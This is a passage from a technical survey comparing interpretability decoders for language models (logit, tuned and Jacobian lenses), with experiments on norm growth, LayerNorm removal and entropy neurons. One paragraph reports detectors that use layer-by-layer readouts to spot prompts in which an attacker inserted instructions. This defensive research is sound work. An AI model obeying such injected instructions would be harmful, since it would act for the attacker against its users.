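Lower perplexity does not show that the tuned lens ranks tokens better, because a decoder can also lower its perplexity by becoming less confident. Two other tests in the paper depend much less on confidence.

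One experiment compared prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top answer to a question stops changing, with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer. It assumed that hard questions take more layers and more training. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks, and the logit lens did better on the other three. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the tuned lens raised the correlation from −0.34 to 0.59. Apart from the effect of the LayerNorm bias, changing only the temperature would have left prediction depth unchanged, so the tuned lens must have changed which answer ranked first.

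In the second test, the researchers intervened on the states of Pythia 160M by replacing, for each lens, the state's component in the ten directions that most affect the readout with the component from another text. They then compared the resulting change in the readout with the change in the model's output, using a cosine that ignores the size of both changes. The tuned lens matched the model somewhat better at every layer, and both lenses matched it better in later layers.

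The effect of the choice of lens depends on the task. Belrose and colleagues trained detectors to spot prompts in which an attacker had inserted instructions, using only how the probabilities of the possible answers changed across the layers of Pythia 12B. On the yes/no benchmark BoolQ, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. On the science questions of SciQ, another scored 0.62 with the tuned lens and 0.75 with the logit lens.

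### Drift that norm growth does not explain

To see why a learned matrix might help, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. For layers $i$ and $j$ with covariances $C_i$ and $C_j$, they computed

$$\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j) = \frac{\langle C_i, C_j\rangle_F}{\lVert C_i\rVert_F\,\lVert C_j\rVert_F}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. If every state at layer $j$ becomes five times as long, every entry of $C_j$ becomes 25 times as large, and the factor cancels, so norm growth does not affect the measure. A constant offset does not affect it either, because a covariance describes how states vary around their average.

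Suppose the states have two coordinates that vary independently, with variances 4 and 1 at one layer. A layer with variances 100 and 25 has a similarity of 1 to it, although its states are five times as long. A layer with variances 1 and 4 has a similarity of 0.47, although its total variance is the same.

With Pythia 12B's two outlier coordinates removed, the similarity between two layers still fell smoothly as the distance between them increased. The remaining drift must come from changes in how the variance is spread over the coordinates or in which coordinates vary together, neither of which is a change of scale.

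Tuned lenses also transferred worse between layers whose covariances differed more. When a lens decoded another layer's states, the increase in its loss had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the two layers' covariances. The increase was small between neighbouring layers.

Scale alone therefore does not explain why the plain lens fails. The plain lens already removes the size of each state, yet the states still drift in ways that, by the covariance measure, are due to neither scale nor offset. But some of this drift may not harm the readout. Later layers write new information, which changes the covariance even if the early content stays in directions the unembedding can read. The covariance also gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, whereas Xu found in experiments on the unembedding that weakly amplified directions can decide between the top two tokens.

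### Fits that would separate the causes

The tuned lens cannot show which distortion caused the plain lens to fail, because its affine map can correct gains, offsets and rotations at once. The map can also change the scale, but only indirectly, because the normalization cancels any constant that multiplies the whole state. If the early state has norm 100 and the map adds a perpendicular offset of length 480, in coordinates where the final gain is close to zero, the norm rises to 490 and the normalization divides by 4.9 times as much. The offset itself adds almost nothing to the logits, so it has much the same effect as final-scale decoding.

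Decoders with fewer parameters would separate these effects. Let $\hat h_l = \tilde h_l / s(h_l)$ be the early state divided by its own size, with the mean removed for LayerNorm, and let $b$ be the bias of the final normalization. The table lists the number of parameters each decoder learns per layer in GPT-2 XL.

| Fit | Decoder for layer $l$ | Numbers learned per layer | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
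| Scale-only | $W_U(\beta_l\, g \odot \hat h_l + b)$ | 1 | Too much or too little confidence |
| Offset-only | $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_l + o_l)$ | 1,600 | The missing average of later layers |
| Diagonal gain | $W_U(\gamma_l \odot \hat h_l + b)$ | 1,600 | A gain that does not suit the layer |
| Full affine | $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(A_l h_l + o_l)$ | 2,561,600 | All of these, and rotation |

The scale-only fit must apply its learned number $\beta_l$ after the normalization's division, which would otherwise cancel it. This fit cannot reorder tokens in a model without a normalization bias. If it removed most of the KL divergence in such a model, the plain lens would have roughly the right ranking but the wrong temperature. If only the full matrix helped, the problem would be a change of direction.

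The offset-only decoder is the first step in Belrose and colleagues' derivation, but they score only the plain lens and the full map in their main results. The offset does not need training, since one can run the model on a large body of text and measure the later layers' average contribution, $m_l$.

These fits overlap, so the total improvement would not equal the sum of their separate improvements. For example, an offset and a smaller $\beta_l$ could each correct part of the error from a residual sink. An experiment would need to fit the decoders both separately and together, then compare them on held-out text. The diagonal gain also has to come after the division, because a learned multiplier applied earlier could shrink an outlier coordinate and so change the denominator, which would mix the two effects again.

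### Probes against lenses

A linear probe replaces the unembedding with a classifier trained on hidden states to predict one chosen property, so it can use any direction in the state.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, compared linear probes with the logit lens on Gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe at each layer to pick the correct answer to analogy questions, and tracked the probability that each method gave to that answer. Both probabilities rose with depth, and the probe's typically rose earlier. They ran the comparison because the logit lens might underestimate what the earlier layers contain, and the result suggests that it does.

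The probe had an advantage, though, because its training labels were the correct answers. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens on the model's output to avoid this. A probe can combine features that the model has computed but not yet combined, and its accuracy then rises early because the probe has done part of the computation itself. The comparison covers only analogy questions, and it does not show whether scale, offset or rotation limited the logit lens.

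The logit lens can miss information that probes recover and still match the model's answers. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-Video-7B, a language model that answers questions about videos. They showed it simple clips of an object moving left, right, up or down and asked for the direction as a multiple-choice question with four options. Probes on the token from which the model answers recovered the direction about 95% of the time across the layers. The logit lens stayed near chance, and so did the model, which answered 27.6% of the questions correctly.

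The probe predicted the direction of motion, whereas the lens had to give the letter of the matching option, and the order of the options varied from question to question. Before fine-tuning, the state contained the direction, but the model had not worked out the letter, so even a perfectly corrected lens should not have shown it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on such questions, it answered 99.7% correctly, and the logit lens's accuracy rose in the late layers until it matched the probe's. A gap between a probe and a lens is therefore not by itself evidence that the lens distorts the state.

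Mazaheri found a similar gap within one model, Qwen3.6-27B. His prompts gave the model different tasks on the same passage, some of which required identifying the passage's language. A single linear probe identified the language in all the tasks he tested, with 58% accuracy when the task did not require it and 81% when the model had to name it. With shuffled labels, the same procedure reached at most 9%. A vocabulary readout ranked the language higher when the task required it, even though the model answered equally well in the two conditions he compared. The model evidently encoded the language in both cases, but in a form closer to words when the task required it.

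How much a lens recovers also depends on how many tokens one reads from it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models yes/no questions about images, then tried to recover other details of the image from the models' internal states. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best layer identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy. A probe given only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer reached 62%. With the scores for all spelling variants of the two words, it reached 84%, so the tuned lens's output still contained most of the information that seemed lost in the two-token readout.

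### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third kind of decoder, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper came out with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post dated 6 July. The lens uses a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the state at layer $l$ changes the final state:

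$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(J_l h_l)$$

The average is over many prompts and over pairs of positions, with the final state at the same token or a later one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an average over 1,000 prompts, while *Silent Alarm* (2026) used 100.

The final state is $h_l$ plus everything that later layers write, so $J_l$ equals the identity matrix plus the later layers' average response to a small change in $h_l$. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens has no offset, so it leaves out the later layers' constant contribution, which the tuned lens can learn.

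$J_l$ is not trained to match the model's output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that it comes from the model's own local linear behaviour, so a failure of the lens can be informative about the architecture. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens learns correlations. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer because its training rewards that answer.

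Belrose and colleagues had tested their tuned lens causally by removing directions one at a time from layer 18 of Pythia 410M. A direction's effect on the lens's output had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model's output. This doesn't answer the objection, because a decoder can depend on the same directions as the model and still translate an intermediate step into the answer that usually follows it.

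The lenses also measure different things. *Silent Alarm* warns against reading the Jacobian lens as a prediction of the next token, because it shows what the state could lead the model to say at some point. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) deliberately keeps the plain logit lens to measure how close a state already is to one that gives the answer directly. A learned map would show what the state becomes after further processing. Late agreement between the plain lens and the output therefore reflects the states and not only a defect of the decoder, unless the lens's scale, gain or offset causes the delay.

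#### Scale and the Jacobian lens

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens gives a readout that doesn't depend on the size of the state, because $J_l$ is linear and the normalization cancels any constant factor. Mazaheri notes that rescaling the states of different layers would multiply $J_l$ by a constant without changing the readout, so he avoids measures that depend on the size of $J_l$.

The tuned lens's output depends on the norm of the state it decodes, because the lens adds an offset of fixed length. The offset should therefore correct the state least at the first position, where norms are largest.

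The scale invariance of the sublayers also limits what a Jacobian can correct. Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so rescaling the state does not change the sublayer's output. If only one sublayer remains before the output, and the Jacobian is computed for a single token at the state being decoded, then $J_l h_l = h_l$ and the readout is the same as the logit lens's. The Jacobian lens therefore differs from the logit lens only because it combines several sublayers and averages over other texts and later positions.

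#### The two lenses on Gemma-3-4B

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. When an answer was visible in the hidden states before the model wrote it, the Jacobian lens showed it one or two layers earlier than the logit lens did.

They also compared the directions the two lenses assign to the same word. The logit lens uses the word's row of the unembedding, $w_t$. The Jacobian lens uses $J_l^\top w_t$, the direction at layer $l$ that most raises the word's score after passing through the average later layers. The average cosine between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. At layer 8 the two directions are almost perpendicular, and rescaling cannot align them.

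Their editing experiments show that the unembedding rows and the Jacobian directions both affect the model's output. In the first, they added a word's direction, scaled to the state's length, to the state at the last token. The unembedding row made the word the model's top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The Jacobian direction did so only from layers 22 to 30 onwards. In the second, they replaced one country or product with another at the token that named it. At layers 20 and 21, the Jacobian directions redirected the answer in 73% of country cases and 45% of product cases, compared with 2% and 16% for the unembedding rows.

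A vector added in an early layer along a word's unembedding row can therefore reach the output largely intact. Much of what the model itself stores in the middle layers lies in other directions, which later layers convert into words. Adding a vector with the same norm as the state is a very large change, so the first experiment shows what the network can pass through, not what it normally writes.

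The Jacobian lens can read some early states but not others. At a country's own token, it ranked the country first or second from layer 1 on. For ordinary words in antonym and translation tasks, it ranked the word about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses did worse, and Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts keeps only what a word does consistently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the lens was most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earliest third of that model remains hard to decode even with a map made for each layer.

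The depth at which an effect appears also depends on how one scores the readout. Mazaheri used the same Jacobian lens to compare tasks that needed the passage's language with tasks that did not. The difference between the tasks was largest at layer 26 of 64 when measured by percentile rank, but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale of rank. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, the percentile scale barely distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth. The 15-layer shift from scoring alone is large compared with the one or two layers that separated the two lenses in Gemma-3-4B.

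### Decoding post-norm networks

All these lenses assume a pre-norm network, and Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their comparison because it is post-norm.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* decodes the post-norm chess network Leela Chess Zero with an adapted logit lens that keeps the later normalizations but removes their biases. Each normalization rescales the state and multiplies it by a gain. The rescalings cancel, so apart from the mean subtraction, the output head receives the early state multiplied by the product of all the later gains. This is a diagonal correction like the one in the table, but it uses the network's own parameters and needs no training. Removing the biases omits part of what the later layers add to every input.

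The decoded moves became stronger with depth. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. The entropy of the move probabilities stayed about constant. The ranking of moves was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking through the middle layers, and the correlation rose sharply only near the end.

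Each normalization in this network resets the length of the stream, so steady norm growth cannot have caused the late agreement. A language model might behave differently from this one 15-layer chess network, but the result shows that late agreement can occur without norm growth.

### Own-scale against final-scale decoding

No study seems to have compared own-scale and final-scale decoding on the same hidden states. Such a comparison may exist under another name, since work on direct logit attribution uses the final scale without calling the method a lens.

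The nearest published test decodes gradients instead of hidden states. *Backward Lens* (2024) projects the gradients of GPT-2 models into the vocabulary and finds that the logit lens is sensitive to vectors with small norms. In an example from GPT-2 medium, normalizing the gradients first gave more tokens related to the target word "Paris" and fewer unclear ones. Dividing a vector by its length does not change the token ranking under raw decoding without a bias, or under the standard lens when $\epsilon$ is negligible. The change in tokens therefore suggests that the gradients were small enough for $\epsilon$ or a bias to matter, which is not normally true of hidden states.

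A direct comparison would be easy to run, but without a normalization bias it could only show differences in confidence. The scale-only fit would be the most informative. A value of $\beta_l$ near 1 would support using the state's own scale, and a value near $1/r$, about 0.2 for layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, would support using the final scale.

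## Experiments that change the scale or the normalization

The decoder comparisons above left the model unchanged. Other researchers have removed normalization layers, switched off neurons that act through the final normalization, or trained networks in ways meant to limit their norms. None set out to explain the logit lens, but their experiments change the quantities on which own-scale and final-scale decoding differ.

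### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from all four GPT-2 models, which have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Their replacement, FakeLN, keeps the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias, but divides every state by the same constant:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + b$$

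The constant $\bar\sigma$ is an estimate of the average standard deviation over many tokens, frozen when the replacement takes place. Each normalization layer gets its own constant. Each replaced layer is then a fixed linear map plus a constant vector.

Replacing all the normalizations at once broke the models beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned on a small fraction of the training data between replacements. They started with the normalizations before the MLPs, then replaced those before attention, and replaced the final normalization last. They also added a penalty at the final normalization that pushed all tokens towards the same standard deviation, because a constant divisor cannot correct for an unusually long state. Some runs still failed when gradients exploded.

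As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps without removing anything. The table gives the average prediction loss on held-out web text:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
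| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals on this text because fine-tuning adapted them to it. The control is a fairer comparison. Relative to it, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.014 to 0.067, or perplexity by 1 to 7%, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. GPT-2 can therefore predict almost as well without dividing each state by its own size in the final step.

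On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01), so a very small share of samples caused the difference. If that share was 0.1%, the losses on those samples must have averaged more than 100,000. LayerNorm makes such values impossible because it gives every state the same length before the gain, which limits how large a logit can become. With a constant divisor, the logits grow in proportion to the state. On a filtered version of The Pile that excluded tokens absent from the fine-tuning text, the model's loss was only 0.025 above that of the best alternative.

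#### Attribution with and without the division

Baroni and colleagues used the new models to test direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they computed its frozen-scale contribution to the correct token's logit. They then subtracted the head's output from the final state, normalized again, and measured how much that logit changed. In the original model, the two values differed on average by 49% of the size of the real change (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). In the fine-tuned control, they differed by 58%.

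The error had to be 0% in the model without LayerNorm, because the two calculations are identical when the last step is linear. The 49% error is more informative. If removing a single head changes the final scale enough to cause an error that large, the scale must matter much more for the logit lens, which removes every later head and MLP at once.

The researchers also expected removing LayerNorm to improve attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of copying an internal state from one prompt into another by multiplying the difference between the two states by the gradient of the output. LayerNorm seemed a likely source of its errors, since the gradient of a normalized logit has no component along the state. The researchers tested the method on 480 prompts that require the model to work out which of two people receives an object, using the residual stream before each block of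 GPT-2 Small. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LayerNorm did not help.

The remaining errors probably come from attention and the MLPs, which are still nonlinear. An early state's direct contribution is exact in these models, but it still poorly predicts what the later layers will do with the state.

#### The missing logit-lens comparison

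The paper's main text does not compare logit-lens readouts before and after the removal. Such a comparison would be useful because, with a constant divisor, the output of a network cut off after layer 5 equals the layer-5 state's contribution to the full output, apart from the bias. In an ordinary model, the two differ by the factor $r$.

The comparison would test whether late alignment depends on dividing each state by its own size. If the top token settled at the same layer in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm, the division could not be what delays it. If it settled earlier without LayerNorm, the normalizations would have influenced how the states develop. Top-token agreement would be a better measure than KL divergence here, because a constant divisor gives early states with small norms small logits and therefore flat distributions.

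Replacing LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed constant $\bar\sigma$ would not test the effect of norm growth, because each layer has its own constant and the constants can grow with the stream. The first position behaves differently, though. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, an attention head in layer 3 raises the norm at that position from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, the norm there stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer. This change also occurred in runs without the penalty on uneven standard deviations.

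### Neurons that act through the final scale

Some neurons in the last MLP have large output weights but barely change any logit directly. Weight decay should shrink such weights unless they are useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work.

The unembedding of GPT-2 Small maps the 768 coordinates of the final state to 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions of that state have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This increases the state's norm, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number.

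Suppose that the final state has norm 300 before such a neuron writes, and that the neuron adds a vector of length 225 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding does not read:

1. The norm becomes $\sqrt{300^2 + 225^2} = 375$.
2. The final normalization divides the state by 1.25 times as much as before.
3. Every logit falls to 80% of its value, apart from the part that comes from the bias.

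If one token leads each of GPT-2's other 50,256 tokens by 14 logits and that lead shrinks to 11.2, the token's probability falls from 96% to 59%. The entropy of the distribution rises from 0.6 to 5.1 nats, but the ranking of the tokens does not change.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated the test with the LayerNorm denominator held at its original value, so that only the neuron's direct effect on the logits remained. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. The team found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not depend on GPT-2's LayerNorm.

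The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, slightly raises the loss when the model is confidently right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron also responds to repeated text, where the model predicts the next token with very high confidence. When the researchers limited the neuron to its usual activation during repeated passages, the output entropy fell by up to 70%.

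#### Consequences for early readouts

Final-scale decoding divides an early state by the size of the final state, which includes what the last layer's entropy neurons wrote. In the example, this would flatten every earlier readout by the same factor of 0.8, although the early states had not changed. Own-scale decoding is not affected, but it misses the neuron's reduction in confidence. Just before the neuron writes, the lens gives the top token 96%, while the model's output gives it 59%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.66 nats, even though they rank all tokens identically. Part of the disagreement just before the end of the network can therefore come from entropy neurons adjusting the model's confidence.

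Tests on models without LayerNorm confirm that the neurons' effect depends on its division. Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three entropy neurons in every version of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing these neurons' activations with their average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, and the researchers suspect that the disabled neurons explain only part of this. The neurons' effect had already weakened in the fine-tuned control, which the researchers attribute to their training settings.

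Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons, called token frequency neurons, that change the ranking directly by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of them, in the last layer of Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the output closer to the tokens' real frequencies, which suggests that the model would otherwise predict common tokens too often. A readout from any earlier layer lacks this correction, which may contribute to the dominance of frequent tokens in early predictions. However, a neuron in the last layer cannot explain why that dominance fades over many layers.

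### Compensation for a removed component

The final scale can also hide the loss of a component. Take an attention head in the last layer that contributes $D$ to a token's logit $z$, and suppose that its removal changes the final scale from $S$ to $S'$. When nothing downstream reacts and the replacement output contributes about zero, the formula that Rushing and Nanda derived simplifies to

$$\frac{z'}{z} = \frac{1 - D/z}{S'/S}$$

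The numerator is the share of the logit that remains, and the denominator is the share of the scale that remains. If removing a head reduces the scale by 2%, the head would seem to have no effect if it supplied 2% of the logit, and removing it would raise the logit if it supplied 1%. Entropy neurons are the extreme case, because they supply almost none of the logit but a considerable part of the scale. In the earlier example, removing the neuron would reduce the norm from 375 to 300 and raise every logit by 25%.

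Rushing and Nanda explain that removing a head usually shortens the state because components often write in similar directions, so a head's output tends to point partly along the stream. Their experiments replace that output with one from unrelated text, which does not restore the lost length. The effect is stronger on tokens where the head contributes a lot, because other components are probably writing towards the same token.

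Their rough estimate that this compensates for about 30% of a head's contribution is also ambiguous. They note in the appendix that, because they capped the percentage for each token, the figure could also mean that the compensation exceeds the head's whole contribution in 30% of cases. The effect would then be often complete and often absent, rather than a typical partial repair.

They treat this kind of compensation as a side effect of taking the model outside its normal conditions, and suggest freezing LayerNorm during such experiments. In the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, $S'$ always equals $S$, so only changes in later layers' outputs can compensate.

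The same formula applies to the logit lens at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, where $r$ is about 4.9. If the early state supplies 20% of a token's final logit, the lens shows $0.20 \times 4.9 = 98\%$ of it. A researcher could conclude that the model had finished its prediction at layer 5, when later layers still supply 80% of the logit. If the early state supplied only 5%, the lens would show about 25%.

Rushing and Nanda also describe an intervention that tests whether later components can use earlier states. In the task with two names, some heads copy the correct name into the output, and backup heads in later layers take over if those heads are missing. When researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the earlier heads had read, the backup heads started copying names too. This intervention is equivalent to deleting everything the model wrote in between. The backup heads read a normalized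 copy of the stream, so its norm was no obstacle, and for this task, at least, the information was also in directions they could use.

### LayerNorm Scaling

In the experiments above, researchers changed a model after its original training, while others try to restrain norm growth during training. One motive is the "curse of depth", the finding that the later layers of pre-norm transformers contribute less than the earlier ones. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical settings. The variance of the last layer's output rose with depth, and individual layers in the deeper models were less useful.

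A remedy that Sun, Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 is LayerNorm Scaling. It divides the output of each normalization in layer $l$ by the square root of $l$. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, uses it in this form:

$$\mathrm{LN}_l(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)$$

Franke and colleagues mention it as one answer to norm growth, alongside designs that keep the residual stream itself normalized.

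If a sublayer's output is proportional to its input, layer 16 now writes a vector a quarter as long as before. If every layer wrote an independent vector of length 1 without the scaling, the norm after 24 layers would be $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$. With the scaling, it would be $\sqrt{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{24}} \approx 1.9$.

LayerNorm Scaling restrains the residual-stream norm at the start of training but does not limit it afterwards. The learned gain is part of the same normalization, so a model could cancel the factor in layer 16 by making its gain four times as large. The scaling also affects attention. Queries and keys are both proportional to the scaled input, so the attention scores at layer 16 start out one-sixteenth as large as they would be without it, and the attention pattern is much flatter. A model trained this way differs from an ordinary one in how every layer learns.

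LayerNorm Scaling has also had mixed results. Srivastava and Kanan trained models with up to 512 layers and found that models using it got worse beyond 96 layers, even with the best learning rate for each method and depth. Standard pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers.

### Depth-grown models and early agreement

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, compared LayerNorm Scaling with two methods of adding layers during training, neither of which changes the normalization. They trained four language models at each of two sizes, 360 million parameters (32 layers) and 1.7 billion parameters (24 layers). The four were a pre-norm baseline, the same model with LayerNorm Scaling, and two depth-grown models. The grown models start with four layers and gain four more at each stage until they reach full depth. MIDAS, an existing method, copies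 the middle block of four layers. LIDAS, the researchers' own variant, copies the four layers around the exact middle of the network.

The researchers fitted a tuned lens to every layer and measured how many of its five most probable tokens were also among the model's final five. They did this on 20 mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The table shows the result for each model, with the 1.7-billion-parameter models' loss on held-out text and their accuracy on a small reasoning task, which asks for the value of a variable after a list of assignments:

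| Model | Overlap with the final top five | Held-out loss | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Reference | 1.96 | 48.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Higher at earlier layers than the baseline | 1.97 | 71.9% |
| MIDAS | Lower than the baseline in later layers | 1.97 | 62.0% |
| LIDAS | Lower than the baseline in later layers | 1.96 | 68.8% |

At both sizes, only the model with LayerNorm Scaling reached overlap with the final prediction earlier than the baseline. The depth-grown models reached it later. At 1.7 billion parameters, the accuracy of the early readouts on the reasoning task followed the same order. The baseline reached its final accuracy by layer 18, the model with LayerNorm Scaling did so sooner, and the depth-grown models kept improving until the last layer. Losses were nearly equal, so the differences in timing do not come from one model predicting text much better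 than the others.

This was the opposite of the intended effect. LayerNorm Scaling was designed to make later layers contribute more, which should have delayed agreement with the output. Kapl and colleagues also skipped single layers and found that skipping late layers disturbed the model with LayerNorm Scaling less than it disturbed the other models. They conclude that the method moved computation to earlier layers, and suggest that the original results may not hold for larger models. Growing a model that also used LayerNorm Scaling made it use its later layers more.

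#### Norm growth or a change in training

The experiment does not establish that norm growth delays alignment, even though LayerNorm Scaling, a method meant to restrain the norm, led to earlier agreement. Kapl and colleagues report no norm curves for their models, so it is unclear whether LayerNorm Scaling reduced norm growth in these runs. They also trained the 360-million-parameter baseline and grown models again from a different random seed, but did not do this for the model with LayerNorm Scaling.

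The scale of the logits does not affect which five tokens rank highest in these RMSNorm models, so the norm cannot change this measure simply by rescaling the logits. If overlap appears earlier in one model than in another, the states themselves, or what a learned map could recover from them, must differ.

A more direct explanation is that LayerNorm Scaling made late layers write less. In the toy calculation with independent writes, the state after 12 of 24 layers lies 45 degrees from the final state. With the scaling, the last 12 layers add so little that the angle is 25 degrees, so the readout should agree with the output at an earlier layer. The smaller writes also slow the norm's growth, but the smaller norm does not cause the earlier agreement.

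The depth-grown models are stronger evidence that training matters by itself. They have the same architecture and normalization as the baseline, but their readouts agreed with the output at a later layer. Training can evidently move the layer of agreement without any direct change to the scale. The models' norms could still differ from the baseline's and would need to be measured.

Other work suggests that limiting the norm need not make agreement come earlier. Li and colleagues' SiameseNorm periodically normalizes the main hidden state, which keeps its size stable across depth. Removing a single layer from their trained model raised the loss more than in a pre-norm baseline, especially on arithmetic. Its layers seem to contribute more, whereas late layers under LayerNorm Scaling contributed less. The test did not include early readouts, but if late layers matter more, one would expect agreement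 to come later.

The curse of depth gives a reason to expect the reverse, that a large residual-stream norm would make readouts agree with the final output at an earlier layer. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* argues that when the stream's norm is large and the layers' writes do not grow with it, the deepest layers approach identity maps, which return their input unchanged. Readouts would then stop changing before the end of the network.

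A clean test would change only the norms. Mazaheri's rescaling does this for a trained model, and own-scale readouts are the same whatever the growth curve, so norm growth could delay their agreement only by influencing what the model learns. Testing that requires training models that differ in norm growth but not in how far each layer can turn the state. The network in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* could be a starting point. It scales each layer's update relative to the current norm, so a layer's ability to turn the state no longer depends on that norm, and a researcher could vary the two separately.

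## Late agreement with the output: scale or direction

Published layer-by-layer curves seldom separate scale from direction. Probability, entropy and KL divergence depend on the size of the logits, but token ranks and cosines do not in a model without bias terms. In such a model, a late change in the ranks therefore requires a change of direction, while a late change that appears only in the probabilities could come from scale alone.

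### Llama 3.1 70B

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B layer by layer on ten random GSM8K problems. Four of their measurements bear on late alignment:

- The residual norm grew quickly and the sublayer outputs seemed to grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's contribution was steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.
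- The cosine between a layer's update and the stream was near zero at the start, positive for a while and then mostly negative until the middle, where it turned positive.
- The KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output began to fall at about the same depth.
- The overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's final five began to rise there too.

They conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the predicted distribution.

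Scale cannot explain the rise in overlap. The paper's two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, use RMSNorm and add no bias to the logits, which the paper writes as $\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)W^{out}$. By the scale identity, the RMS that divides the state therefore does not affect the top five tokens, and neither does the state's length under raw decoding.

The KL divergence is less informative than the overlap, because it also falls when a readout that already ranks tokens as the output does becomes about as confident as the output. Since the overlap started rising at the depth where the KL divergence started falling, the two curves together are better explained by a change of direction than by a change of scale alone.

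#### Small turns with large effects

The cosine results seem to conflict with this conclusion. An update that points along the stream only lengthens it, and in the second half of the layers, updates are small and point partly along the stream. For example, an update 30% as long as the stream with a cosine of −0.2 turns the stream by 17 degrees and shortens it by 1.5%. An update 10% as long with a cosine of +0.2 turns it by 5.5 degrees and lengthens it by 2.5%. So the stream may turn less per layer in the half where its readout changes most.

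This is possible because the unembedding responds strongly to some directions and weakly to others. If a state has norm 100 and its component in the directions with a strong response has length 20, an update of length 20 in another of those directions, orthogonal to the state, turns the whole state by 11 degrees but turns that component by 45. Late layers can therefore reorder the tokens with small updates in those directions.

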